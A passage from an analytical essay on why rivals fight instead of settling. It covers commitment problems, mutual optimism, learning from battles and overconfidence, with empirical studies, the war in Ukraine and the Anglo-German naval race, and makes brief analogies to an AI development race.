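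But from next year rival 1 could expect 0.75 × 80 = 60 a year from a war. It would then demand at least 60, which would leave rival 2 with 40 at most. Rival 1 can promise not to do this, but rival 2 has no reason to believe it. If both rivals value next year's income at 90% of this year's, peace gives rival 2 at most 100 + (9 × 40) = 460, even if rival 1 hands over the whole 100 this year. Fighting now is worth 10 × 48 = 480, so rival 2 attacks.

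For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. In the example Δ is 0.35 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.28 and the condition holds. If rival 1's chance were going to rise only to 60%, the left side would be 0.16 and the rivals could keep the peace.

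Better information cannot bring a settlement here, because neither rival is wrong about anything. Their estimates of their own chances add up to exactly 1 this year and next. Accurate information could even prevent a settlement. If rival 2 wrongly expected rival 1's chance to rise only to 60%, it would settle, but an accurate intelligence report would lead it to attack. The shift in the rivals' chances could be even larger in an AI race if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage.

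Powell thinks a lack of information alone does not easily explain the approach to the Second World War. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning his aims would have let them make an offer that satisfied him. Instead, after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that it was unwilling to satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not see "any way of accommodating him". Powell accepts that uncertainty affected the timing, and doubts that Hitler would have pressed Poland that spring if he had known Britain would stand firm. Powell thinks Britain and Germany would have fought eventually anyway, but he acknowledges that this is a judgement about something that did not happen.

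He also argues that disputes over prizes that cannot be divided are really commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser might not honour the draw.

He also argues that arms races can lead to war because even a stable balance of power may cost too much to maintain. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose two very patient states spend 15% of their combined resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy 10%. At least one of them would rather fight, however well they know each other's strength. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, finds this explanation unconvincing for modern wars because they cost so much.

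### Which causes produce the worst wars

Weisiger mainly asks why a few wars are so much more destructive than the rest. The median war between states over the past two centuries lasted about four months. The roughly 10% of wars that were both intense and more than a year long caused 86% of all battle deaths.

He argues that overconfidence cannot explain these. Once a war begins, events are bound to disappoint at least one side. The loser of a battle is usually more surprised than the winner and changes its expectations more, so the two sides' estimates move closer together. This happens faster when the fighting is more intense. A war that begins with overconfidence may therefore be intense or long, but should not be both. In 1939, for example, the Japanese fought the Soviet Union at Nomonhan believing that their troops were superior. A Soviet offensive in August showed that they were wrong,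 and by mid-September they had accepted that they had lost.

A war to prevent a rival's rise may have no such limit. Winning a battle seldom removes the cause of the rise, such as a larger population or a faster-growing economy. The declining state therefore tends to have large aims and take big risks to achieve them, and it may keep fighting after several defeats if it still thinks it can stop the rise.

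The distrust can go further when one side decides that its opponent is aggressive by nature. It then believes any deal would only give the opponent time to prepare another attack, so it demands unconditional surrender, even when victory is uncertain and would bring heavy losses. Weisiger finds only four wars between states since 1816 in which this happened: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the European and Pacific wars of the Second World War, and the Iran-Iraq War. Paraguay most likely lost more than half its population in the first of these.

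In his account, this belief came from a misunderstanding. A state that feared decline attacked a country that did not intend to do what the attacker feared. The target knew the stated reason for the attack was false, so it concluded that the attacker simply wanted conquest. Battles can correct mistakes about strength, but in these wars more fighting did not correct the target's mistake about the attacker's intentions.

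Weisiger's statistics support part of this. Wars that followed larger shifts in relative power were unusually destructive, mainly because they were hard to settle. But he has no direct measure of which wars began with overconfidence, so he tests that claim indirectly. His explanation of unconditional surrender rests on four cases. He also acknowledges that a preventive war can be short if one side wins quickly, as the United States did in the conventional phase of the 2003 Iraq War.

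### Strength or promises

Many wars end by negotiation, which is hard to explain if war is blamed entirely on untrustworthy promises. Fearon says that most wars between states and perhaps a third of civil wars end this way, and not always because an outsider guaranteed the peace. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing theories of the commitment problem do not meet Blainey's requirement that an explanation of war should also explain peace. In their own model, as Fearon describes it, war can destroy so many resources that a surprise attack is no longer worth making, and the states can then keep an agreement. Weisiger suggests that a declining state may also negotiate once defeats have shown that it cannot stop its rival's rise. So a negotiated peace does not prove that the rivals fought because they disagreed about their strength.

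Outside guarantees are another possible remedy. If an outsider could hold Fearon's government to its word, weak rebels could safely accept a modest offer. Similarly, Powell's declining state would have no reason to attack if an outsider could hold the rising state to the 42–58 split. Fearon suggests such guarantees when the problem is that promises aren't credible, and better military analysis from outsiders when the problem is mutual optimism. But the guarantor has to be able to restrain a state that has just become stronger, and it is hard to see who could do that if the rivals are the two most powerful states in the world.

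Monitoring can help if the deal limits the shift in power. In the example, the rivals could keep the peace if rival 1's chance of winning stayed below 65%. A cap on rival 1's growth might therefore work if rival 2 could detect a violation early enough to respond. Monitoring helps much less if rival 1 only promises to be generous later, because rival 2 already expects it to break the promise and will be too weak by then to do much about it. Inspections can also be dangerous for the state that allows them. Fearon believes Saddam Hussein thought that any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also let it undermine his regime.

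Powell distinguishes two obstacles to settlement by asking whether rivals would still fight if they knew everything about each other's strength. If they would settle, the obstacle was their beliefs about strength, and fighting or some less destructive source of evidence might remove it. Rivals who would still fight were instead held back from settling by their beliefs about whether promises would be kept. Powell expects many real cases to combine the two problems.

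Fearon's rebel case is one such combination. The government would not fight the rebels if it knew how strong they were, but it has to fight to find out because it cannot make a binding offer. In 2007 he thought such wars would be very short if the government could make binding offers quickly enough. His later results with Jin suggest that promises matter less in this case than he first thought. They matter most when power is about to shift a lot, since the rivals may then fight even if they fully agree about who would win.

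## The case that rivals misread the results

In the models so far, rivals disagree because they know different things, and they draw correct conclusions from every battle and every refusal. Blainey instead attributed rivals' optimism to national moods and wishful thinking. Such optimism is a mistake, and leaders who overrate themselves before a war may continue to do so as they see the results of battles.

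### Whether two sound reasoners would ever fight

Some theorists doubt that private information alone can make two rational rivals optimistic enough to fight. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this doubt with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If either declines, nothing happens.

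Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Three of Bob's six possible numbers are lower and only two are higher, so the game looks worth playing if the fee is less than 1/6. But Bob reasons the same way and declines with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and the best Alice can hope for is a tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should he. Then only players with a 5 or 6 would play, so a 5 can at best tie and should decline too. Players with a 6 would be paying the fee for a certain tie, so nobody plays, whatever they roll.

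Fey and Ramsay prove that war cannot be better than a settlement for both rivals if they share a common prior, war requires both to stand firm, and both can see that war is coming. Averaged across all the situations in which war would break out, the rivals' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under a settlement. Because war also has costs, at least one rival must do worse on average by fighting than by settling.

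Their result also covers some leaders who ignore bad news, as long as they never rule out the truth. A leader who refuses to read a discouraging report, for example, knows less about the war but doesn't form a false belief about it.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object to the assumption in Fey and Ramsay's model that either side can prevent a war by choosing to negotiate. A state cannot turn down an invasion the way someone can turn down a bet and lose nothing. In one of the paper's examples, two states have equal chances of winning and each would suffer losses worth a quarter of the prize in a war, so fighting is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's assumption the first can prevent this by choosing to negotiate. Both states have complete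 information, so Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the peace has nothing to do with their beliefs.

In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a state makes one offer without knowing whether its opponent is weak or strong, and a refusal means war. Suppose a strong opponent has a 70% chance of winning, a weak one has a 30% chance, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong opponent will accept 0.6 and a weak one 0.2. According to their formula, the state should offer only 0.2 unless it is more than two-thirds sure that its opponent is strong. If it offers 0.2 and the opponent is strong, war breaks out. They call this mutual optimism.

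They use the term differently from the bargaining formula, where it means only that the two sides' estimates add up to more than 100%. If the state is 60% sure that its opponent is strong, it puts its own chance of winning at 46%, while a strong opponent puts its own at 70%. The two sides would demand shares of at least 0.36 and 0.6, which total less than 1, so a deal is possible. But the state does better on average by gambling on the low offer. If it is 80% sure, the estimates add up to 108%, yet it makes the generous offer and there is no war.

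In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one. The dispute is partly about definitions. Slantchev and Tarar model consent to war more realistically, and their objection applies to races too, since a company that stops building AI does not stop its competitors. Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and do not claim that those assumptions hold in every crisis.

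The lesson of the dice game, that a sound reasoner treats a rival's willingness to fight as evidence of its strength, does not depend on this dispute. But Slantchev and Tarar point out that a leader who thinks the enemy is incapable of seeing the obvious will learn nothing from its willingness to fight. Such a leader may even welcome the chance to punish the enemy for its mistake.

### Rivals who start from different beliefs

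Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, drop the assumption of a common prior. Their two nations start with different beliefs about who would win a war fought to the end. Knowing that they disagree does not change either nation's beliefs, but battles do. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, cites this model among several in which battles change both sides' estimates until a settlement becomes possible.

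Suppose, for example, that rival 1 is as confident as if it had won eight of ten earlier battles, while rival 2 believes what it would if rival 1 had won only two of the ten. Rival 1 puts its chance of winning a battle at 80%, and rival 2 puts it at 20%. Each then adds the real results to its imaginary record. If rival 1 wins five of the first ten real battles, the estimates move to 65% and 35%, so the gap between them halves. The gap would halve whoever won those battles, because both rivals add the same results.

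If one last battle will decide the war and would bring the two sides combined losses worth 20% of the prize, they can settle after twenty battles. If each side held its initial view as firmly as if it had already seen a hundred battles, they would need two hundred. So battles can overcome a difference in priors, but one side may collapse first.

Smith and Stam's model also implies that a new dispute is less likely to lead to war if the previous war was long. If war does break out again, the longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter the new one will probably be. This makes sense if the rivals remember what they learned from the last war.

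Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, ask where the different priors come from. If they come from education, culture or experience, they reflect differences in information, which a model with a common prior can include. Fey and Ramsay think that otherwise, explaining war by different priors is much like saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, reply that their own approach is useful for studying how rational rivals who disagree might settle.

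In a 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay show that rivals who share a prior but process information badly can behave exactly like rivals who reason perfectly from different priors. Different priors can therefore represent wishful thinking. On this reading, Smith and Stam's model suggests that battles can correct wishful thinking if both sides interpret the results the same way.

### When accurate news makes things worse

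Even rivals who reason correctly can disagree more for a while. Fey and Ramsay's 2005 comment gives an example with six equally likely situations. Country A would win a war against country B in situations 1 and 2 and lose in the others. The true situation is 2. A has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, while B has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Then both learn that situation 3 is false. A already knew this, so its estimate stays at one third, but B now puts A's chance at one half.

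Here the disagreement leaves more room for a deal, because A puts its chance of winning at a third and B puts its own at a half. But suppose B would win in situations 1 and 2 instead. After the same news, A would put its chance at two thirds and B would put its own at a half, so accurate information would have created mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay note that the estimates converge once the countries have learned enough.

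*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that accurate news can also make war more likely by changing what a state demands. In its model, a state makes a single offer without knowing its chance of winning, which at first it considers equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If fighting would make each side lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize, the state demands 90% of the prize, and there is an 80% chance of war.

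Now suppose the state first fights a skirmish, which it is as likely to win as the war itself. If it loses, it reduces its demand to 70%, but the chance of war rises to 84%. The loss suggests that the opponent is stronger and will hold out for more, and the state's concession does not fully offset this. If the state wins the skirmish, the chance of war falls to 67%. A win and a loss are equally likely beforehand, so the information from the skirmish reduces the average risk to about 76%. Fey also shows that in the very long run, the uncertainty disappears and so does the risk of war.

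### Explaining a defeat away

These rivals all interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose a side is 80% sure that it is stronger. It expects to lose 20% of its battles if it is stronger and 80% if it is weaker. If it then loses a battle, its odds of being stronger fall from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%, because a loss is four times as likely if it is weaker.

But its generals may blame the weather. They might argue that in such a storm their army would have lost 80% of the time even if it was stronger, and 90% of the time if it was weaker. On this view, the loss is only 1.125 times as likely if the army is weaker, so their confidence falls only to 78%.

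If the storm was as bad as the generals say, 78% is the correct estimate, and the other side should not treat its victory as strong evidence either. But a side that makes excuses only for its losses can end up with a badly wrong estimate. The table shows what happens if it wins two battles out of ten, which is what it should expect if it is the weaker side.

| How the side interprets results | Confidence after one loss | Confidence after 2 wins and 8 losses |
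|---|---|---|
| Takes every result at face value | 50% | 0.1% |
| Discounts wins and losses alike | 78% | 66% |
| Excuses losses but takes wins at face value | 78% | 96% |

A side that blames the weather for its wins as well as its losses still learns from them, though slowly. If it excuses only its losses, it becomes more confident even while losing four battles out of five. An opponent that takes the results at face value also becomes almost certain that it is stronger. If the stronger side is bound to win in the end, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning then add up to nearly 200%, and the battles have made a settlement harder to reach. The same habit would do little harm in the stronger side, since its confidence would be justified and its opponent would learn from losing.

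Overconfidence can also distort what people learn about the conditions they face. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack model someone who overrates their own ability and never questions it. When results disappoint, this person blames outside conditions. They then adapt to conditions they believe are worse than they are, which makes the results worse still.

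For example, suppose a commander's army contributes 60 points to the result of a campaign, but the commander thinks it contributes 70. Conditions contribute 40, which the commander at first judges correctly. The plan has to suit the conditions, and the result falls by half of any difference between the real conditions and those the plan assumes. The commander expects 110 points and gets 100. Still believing the army contributes 70, the commander concludes that conditions contribute only about 33. The commander plans for 33, gets about 97, and lowers the estimate of the conditions again, to 29.

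This continues until the commander believes the conditions are worth only 20. The result is then 90, which is what an army worth 70 would achieve in such conditions. The result no longer surprises the commander, who therefore has no reason to doubt the army. Learning has made the results worse without correcting the original mistake. Heidhues and his co-authors find that underconfidence does much less damage, because the errors it causes are self-limiting.

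Rivals may also judge the war by different measures. In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner argued that wartime organisations cannot follow everything, so they rely on a few indicators, usually numbers, and respond mainly when these change sharply. The US Army in Vietnam, for instance, counted enemy dead. Suppose an attacker gains ground every month but loses two soldiers for every one the defender loses. If the attacker looks at territory and the defender looks at casualties, both will think they are winning, even if they agree on every fact. Ramsay cites Gartner's book for the idea that organisations may reconsider their strategies after high-profile events, so one dramatic defeat might teach a government more than many small ones.

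### Whether repeated feedback cures overconfidence

Some experimental evidence suggests that overconfidence leads to fighting. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had people play simulated conflicts. The players tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The study does not settle whether losing repeatedly would have changed their minds.

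Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed against each other repeatedly for substantial rewards and learned after each round how they had done compared with the others. The managers still predicted better future results than they had reason to expect. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those who did so tended to be the ones who made overconfident predictions. The researchers think the managers may be motivated to believe in their own ability. The managers' situation is a better parallel to a long contest than a single game is, because they had real money at stake and received feedback many times.

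*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* reports a similar pattern among investors. Participants recalled their most important recent trades and then looked up the actual returns. They remembered their returns as higher than they had been, and those with larger errors were more overconfident and traded more often. Some errors came from remembering a trade as more profitable than it was, and others from forgetting bad trades altogether. According to *Why are investors so cocky?*, an article by the same researchers in The Conversation, about 900 investors took part in three studies, 401 of them in the first. They were mostly men, recruited through online forums and panels.

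Conlon cites later studies, from 2022 to 2024, in which other economists found similar links between people's mistaken memories and their mistaken expectations about their productivity at work, their self-control or stock market returns. These links do not prove that bad memory causes overconfidence, since confident people may guess that they did well when they cannot remember.

The third investor study tested the cause more directly. Investors who looked up their past trades were less overconfident, and traded less, than investors who relied on memory. So feedback can reduce overconfidence if people have the actual results in front of them when they decide.

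Governments should be less forgetful than a single investor because they keep records and employ people to study them. A rival would also have to forget a great deal to stay confident after a clear run of defeats. In the earlier example, a side that takes every result at face value would have to forget six of its eight losses to remain 80% sure that it was stronger.

Excuses are harder to correct than bad memory, because a government can have a perfect record of its defeats and still blame them on the weather. It would help if the government decided before a battle what result would change its mind, or had people who did not plan the battle interpret the result. After the Japanese defeat at Nomonhan in 1939, for instance, the field commanders prepared a new offensive, and the high command in Tokyo had to order them to stop. However, the managers and investors in these studies faced nothing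 like a war, so the studies do not show how often governments at war make such excuses.

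## What the record of wars and arms races shows

The three accounts make different predictions about when wars end. If battles bring the rivals' estimates together, a war should become more likely to end as more battles are fought. If rivals fight on because they cannot trust each other's promises, further battles should have little effect on the chance of peace. If leaders explain their defeats away, a war may last until they are replaced. Political scientists have tested some of these predictions with data on battles, deaths and peace talks. Arms races offer another kind of evidence, because they let rivals compare their strength without fighting.

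### Battle days and the end of wars

Earlier statistical studies compared whole wars, or years of war, so they could not show what governments learned from particular battles. Ramsay instead compared battles, using a US Army collection that covers 379 battles in 15 wars, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to Israel's war in Lebanon in 1982. He split the larger wars into pairs of opponents, which gave him 35 pairs, and treated the last recorded battle between each pair as the end of their war. He then looked for how these final battles, about 9% of the total, differed from the rest.

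Ramsay measured how much the opponents could have learned by adding up the days they had spent in battle. In Smith and Stam's model, each extra day should make peace more likely. But Ramsay found that the chance of a war ending rises over roughly the first 30 to 40 battle days and then falls over a long range. After 250 to 300 battle days, the two sides are less likely to stop than they were after their first battle. At the far extreme, the chance rises steeply again.

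Ramsay interprets this as screening, although here the war itself sorts the opponents, whereas in the bargaining models the offers do. Some states go to war because they bluffed and their opponent did not back down. These states never wanted a long war, so they settle within weeks. The wars that remain are mostly between states that would fight even if they knew everything about each other, and more battles do little to make them settle. Ramsay attributes the final rise to exhaustion. On this reading, learning ends the short wars, but something else, such as the commitment problem, must explain the long ones.

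However, sorting could produce the same curve without any bluffing. Suppose half of all wars have a 30% chance of ending each month, and the other half have only a 5% chance because the rivals' estimates started much further apart. In the first month, 17.5% of the wars end. By the seventh month, most of the easier wars are over, and only about 8% of those still going end that month. The average chance has halved, although no single war has become harder to end. So even when the curve falls, battles may be slowly correcting both sides' beliefs in the long wars too.

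When Ramsay allowed for lasting differences between wars and between decades, the curve kept its shape but became less certain. If battle days made no difference, a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 11% of the time, compared with less than 5% in his main analysis.

Ramsay also found that a war was less likely to end while the state that started it was winning more battles than it lost, and more likely to end when that state was losing. This revives the old worry that victories delay peace, which Slantchev's model had seemed to resolve. Ramsay found little evidence for Gartner's suggestion that governments reconsider after dramatic events. A battle whose losses departed sharply from the earlier trend was somewhat more likely to be the last, but he could not rule out chance. He notes that one surprising battle may owe a lot to luck, so a sensible leader would not change course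 because of it.

The data have serious gaps. Most of the wars involve Western powers or Israel. The data include no naval battles, so the Russo-Japanese War ends with the land battle of Mukden, more than two months before the Japanese destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. The fighting on Okinawa in 1945 has more than twenty entries, while the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland has one. Leaving out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars did not change the shape of the curve. But a count of battle days measures only the amount of fighting, so ten days of indecisive shelling count as much as ten days in which one army collapses.

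### Worsening results and new leaders

In *Learning from the Battlefield*, Weisiger (2016) measured fighting by estimating when each country's battle deaths occurred in every war between states listed by the Correlates of War project, the standard catalogue of modern wars. He found that settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, and that a country is more likely to make concessions when its battlefield results have worsened. Short spikes in intensity do not make settlement more likely, which is a little surprising because his 2013 book argued that intense fighting corrects overconfidence faster. One possible reason is that a big offensive kills many people before anyone knows whether it has worked.

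Weisiger's first finding supports the view that governments learn from fighting, and it conflicts with the long decline in Ramsay's curve. The two studies cover different wars and use different measures, and either difference may explain the disagreement. Weisiger covers far more wars, which is a good reason to give his result more weight. But deaths are an awkward measure of what governments learn. Historians' estimates of casualties at the battle of Tuyutí in the Paraguayan War, for example, range from 7,000 to 16,000. Governments also sometimes accept heavy losses because they think an objective is worth them.

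He also found that new leaders sometimes end wars that their predecessors would not. Leaders with no political ties to the leader in power when the war began are more likely to take office when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it once they do. The pattern is strongest in autocracies. Sardinia's war against Austria shows how quickly a new leader can act. King Charles Albert abdicated on 23 March 1849 after a long run of defeats. His successor opened talks three days later, and the talks ended the war within the week. However, the new king was Charles Albert's son, so this was not a case of an outsider ending the war.

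Weisiger treats such changes of leader as part of how a country learns. They also fit the view that leaders misread results, since a leader who chose the war has the most reason to blame a defeat on bad weather. But the old leader may have understood the results and fought on anyway. A ruler who expects to lose power after a defeat may prefer a 10% chance of winning to peace, even if peace would be better for the country. In both cases, battles lead to a settlement only when they change who is in charge.

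Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, studied 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991. He reasoned that the outcome is hardest to predict when the two armies are about the same size, so those wars should last longest. In a 2003 talk on the study, he reported that half of the wars lasted less than six months. His estimates from that talk imply that evenly matched armies fought about three times as long as very unequal ones, other things being equal, as the learning models predict. But very unequal wars may also be short because the stronger army wins quickly, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

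Slantchev also expected the state that started a war to get worse terms the longer the war lasted, because that state would gradually learn that its opponent was strong. How a war is going can affect how long it lasts, so he first predicted each war's length from conditions before it began. He found that attackers did worse in the wars he had predicted would be long.

Losses during the war also mattered. Attackers with heavier losses than their opponents tended to do badly even when they had a larger population to draw on, while those with lighter losses tended to do well even with fewer reserves. Slantchev concludes that what states learn in a war outweighs what they knew before it. His method correctly classified 61% of the wars as defeat, concessions, gains or victory, compared with 36% for guessing the most common result every time. But heavy losses also weaken an army, so a state that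 loses many soldiers may accept poor terms because it can no longer fight well, rather than because of what it has learned.

He also found that stronger attackers were slower to change their expectations. They may have been excusing their defeats, but they may also have been reasoning soundly, since a state with good grounds for thinking it is stronger should need more defeats to change its mind.

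### When warring states talk

For *Words of War*, Min (2025) compiled daily records of battles and peace talks in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to see when fighting leads to negotiation. The two sides were negotiating on 17% of the days. Only about a quarter of the 189 periods of talks ended the war. The share was 34% when the warring states sought the talks themselves and 14% when outsiders had pushed them into talking.

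Min explains the difference by the risk a state takes when it asks for talks. Asking can look weak and encourage the enemy to fight harder, so states left to themselves rarely do it until one side is clearly winning. By then they usually want a deal. Outside pressure removes the stigma, because a state can say that it is only obliging the mediators. It also lets a state negotiate with no intention of settling, which Min calls insincere. In 1948, for instance, both Israel and the Arab states used a truce arranged by the United Nations to rearm for the next round of fighting.

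He tested this by comparing wars before and after 1945, when the United Nations and other institutions made outside pressure much more common. His main measure was how far the battles of the previous sixty days had favoured one side.

| | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks that outsiders prompted | 23% | 67% |
| Effect of one more unit of recent imbalance on the chance that talks start | +15% | +9%, possibly chance |
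| Effect of one more unit on the chance that talks end the war | +27% | +122% |

A clear trend on the battlefield made talks more likely to succeed in both periods. The last figure is very uncertain, since the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to over 300%. Many other things changed after 1945, including the arrival of nuclear weapons, so Min also compared wars by who fought them. Outsiders prompted 59% of talks when only minor powers were fighting, but 20% when a major power was involved. This fits his argument because major powers are harder to pressure.

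He found that recent battles predict talks and settlements, but the balance of all the battles since the war began mostly does not. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest learning models. In Slantchev's model, the order of the results doesn't matter because strength never changes. Real armies gain allies, lose their best soldiers and learn new tactics, so it may be reasonable for governments to give more weight to recent results. Or governments may be forgetting the older ones.

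Min also finds that clear trends predict negotiation much better than stalemates do. This challenges a well-known theory that wars become ripe for settlement when both sides are stuck and suffering. It also counts against part of Slantchev's principle of convergence, under which a long stalemate should lead to negotiation if it convinces both sides that a draw is likely. Warring sides seem to need evidence that one of them is ahead.

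By June 1951, after a year of the Korean War in which the front had moved almost the whole length of the peninsula and back, leaders on both sides privately accepted that neither could win outright. Armistice talks began in July and lasted, with interruptions, for two more years and over 700 meetings. For much of that time they were deadlocked over how to return prisoners of war. Min used a computer analysis of the transcripts to judge how seriously each side was negotiating, and compared this with daily military reports. He found that both delegations discussed terms more seriously when recent fighting had favoured one side, and turned to accusations and propaganda when it was indecisive. He found no steady movement towards agreement.

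Min's work mostly supports the view that rivals learn enough from fighting to settle, but it suggests that what they learn is less durable than the models imply. In Korea, knowing that neither side could win did not lead to a deal, and the good effects of a clear battlefield trend faded when the trend did.

### Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is the hardest recent case for the learning models to explain, because the two sides have seen years of results and still have not settled. The full-scale invasion of February 2022 began with the kind of mistake the models describe. Sticher's *Why a Settlement in Ukraine Remains Out of Reach* presents the invasion as a textbook example of imperfect information. Russia planned to take Kyiv within days, and when that failed, it changed to a long war of attrition.

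Information about the fighting is now unusually good. Drones let both armies spot almost any large concentration of troops near the front, according to Meduza's *What the fourth year of Russia’s full-scale invasion of Ukraine revealed*. The results have also been fairly consistent. The Moscow Times' *Russia's War on Ukraine Isn't at a Stalemate. That Encourages Escalation* (2026), an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, puts Russia's gains in 2025 at less than 1% of Ukraine's territory and its losses at more than 416,000 troops. Outsiders still disagree about the losses, and a Meduza investigation suggests that some higher Western estimates rest on manipulated data.

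Ukraine's and Russia's demands have moved closer together, as the learning models predict. Ukraine used to insist on recovering all its territory, and Russia on taking all of the four regions it claims. In early 2026 Meduza reported that the main dispute had narrowed to the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still held, and that both sides seemed to accept that their original aims were out of reach. Yet each still expected the other to become exhausted first.

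The political scientists Hein Goemans and Branislav Slantchev, quoted by the University of Rochester, argue that the war cannot end while the two sides have "wildly different expectations" about what would happen if both fought on. They regard behaviour and battles as much better evidence than what politicians say. In their view, the two sides learn from fighting but have not yet learned enough to end the war. This is difficult to test because nobody outside the two governments knows what their leaders expect. Without separate evidence of those expectations, it is circular to infer from the lack of a settlement that they still differ.

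Min (2025), in *Could a U.S. Peace Initiative Backfire in Ukraine?*, also assumes that the two sides learn from fighting. In February 2025 he advised against pressing for talks until one side had shown that it was clearly superior on the battlefield. He predicted that American pressure would not end the war but would help Russia regroup and blame Ukraine. The war has continued, but people who blame this on broken promises or misread results would have predicted it too.

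The institute's analysis is closer to the view that rivals misread results. The institute describes Russia as unable to win at present but unwilling to accept this, largely because of President Putin's obsession with Ukraine. But it also says that Russia has mobilised only a small part of its potential strength, for fear of unrest at home. If so, the battles so far have tested only the army that Russia chose to send. A Russian leader could accept every result since 2022 and still believe that full mobilisation would win the war.

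Meduza's explanation, that each side is waiting for the other to tire, resembles Langlois and Langlois's model. Fighting at the front reveals little about how long either society will put up with the war. The two sides could agree about who would win the next battle and still be mutually optimistic, each expecting to outlast the other.

Ukraine's demands also point to a commitment problem. Ukraine wants Western security guarantees, including allied troops and a binding promise from the US Congress to defend it against another attack. These would matter much less if it trusted Russia to keep a deal. President Zelensky has also refused to withdraw from the rest of Donetsk, citing Georgia, which drifted back under Russian influence after losing a short war in 2008. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Zelensky was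 ready to accept a ceasefire along the existing front line without recognising Russia's annexations. The remaining obstacles included Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European forces in Ukraine.

In November 2026, after American-mediated negotiations with Russia in Abu Dhabi, the Ukrainian delegate Davyd Arakhamia said that a resolution was possible by the end of the year, Meduza reported in *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) were less hopeful in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*. The two sides had agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each, but the Russian negotiators claimed to have no authority even to discuss ending attacks on Ukraine's energy grid. On 4 December, Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*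 that Ukraine and its allies were preparing for further talks with Russia.

The war in Ukraine seems to fit a combination of the three views. Fighting corrected Russia's first and largest mistake within weeks and has since narrowed both sides' demands. It has been much less useful for judging how long the enemy can endure, and it cannot make a Russian promise trustworthy. Weisiger found in other wars that a change of leader can lead to peace, but neither country has changed its leader since the invasion.

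### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Tirpitz, who led the programme, hoped to make the fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. In 1906 the British completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. This also wiped out much of Britain's lead, since naval strength now depended on how many ships of the new type each country had.

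The British could learn a good deal about the German navy without fighting. The German parliament voted on the naval programme in public, and a battleship took two or three years to build in a yard that foreign visitors could often see. A finished battleship is a hard-to-fake signal of strength, but it was much less clear how fast Germany could build more. In the winter of 1908–09 the British Admiralty heard that German firms were collecting materials early and expanding their capacity to make guns. It feared that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and perhaps 21. The German government replied that it would have only 13, and not until the end of that year.

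The British did not believe what the Germans told them, as Fearon's argument about statements that are easy to make would suggest, and ordered eight dreadnoughts in a single year. But the Germans had told the truth. They had nine dreadnoughts in service in the spring of 1912 and 13 by the end of the year. By then Britain had built most of its eight, and it did not cut its programme when the alarm proved false.

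More importantly, Germany learned that Britain would pay whatever it took to stay ahead. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60% lead in dreadnoughts and would build two for every ship Germany added to its existing plans. Germany added three anyway, but then began to put more of its money into the army. In early 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones.

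Germany slowed its naval building somewhat once it was clear that it could not catch up, although its fear of Russia and France also gave it good reason to spend more on the army. Britain kept spending more, and the two countries never agreed on a formal limit. When the British war minister, Lord Haldane, visited Berlin in 1912, the Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for naval concessions, and Britain refused. Churchill's proposal that both countries stop building for a year also failed. By then they knew each other's naval strength quite well and disagreed mainly about what each would do in a war on the continent. They went to war in 1914 for reasons that had little to do with the number of battleships.

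### The missile gap

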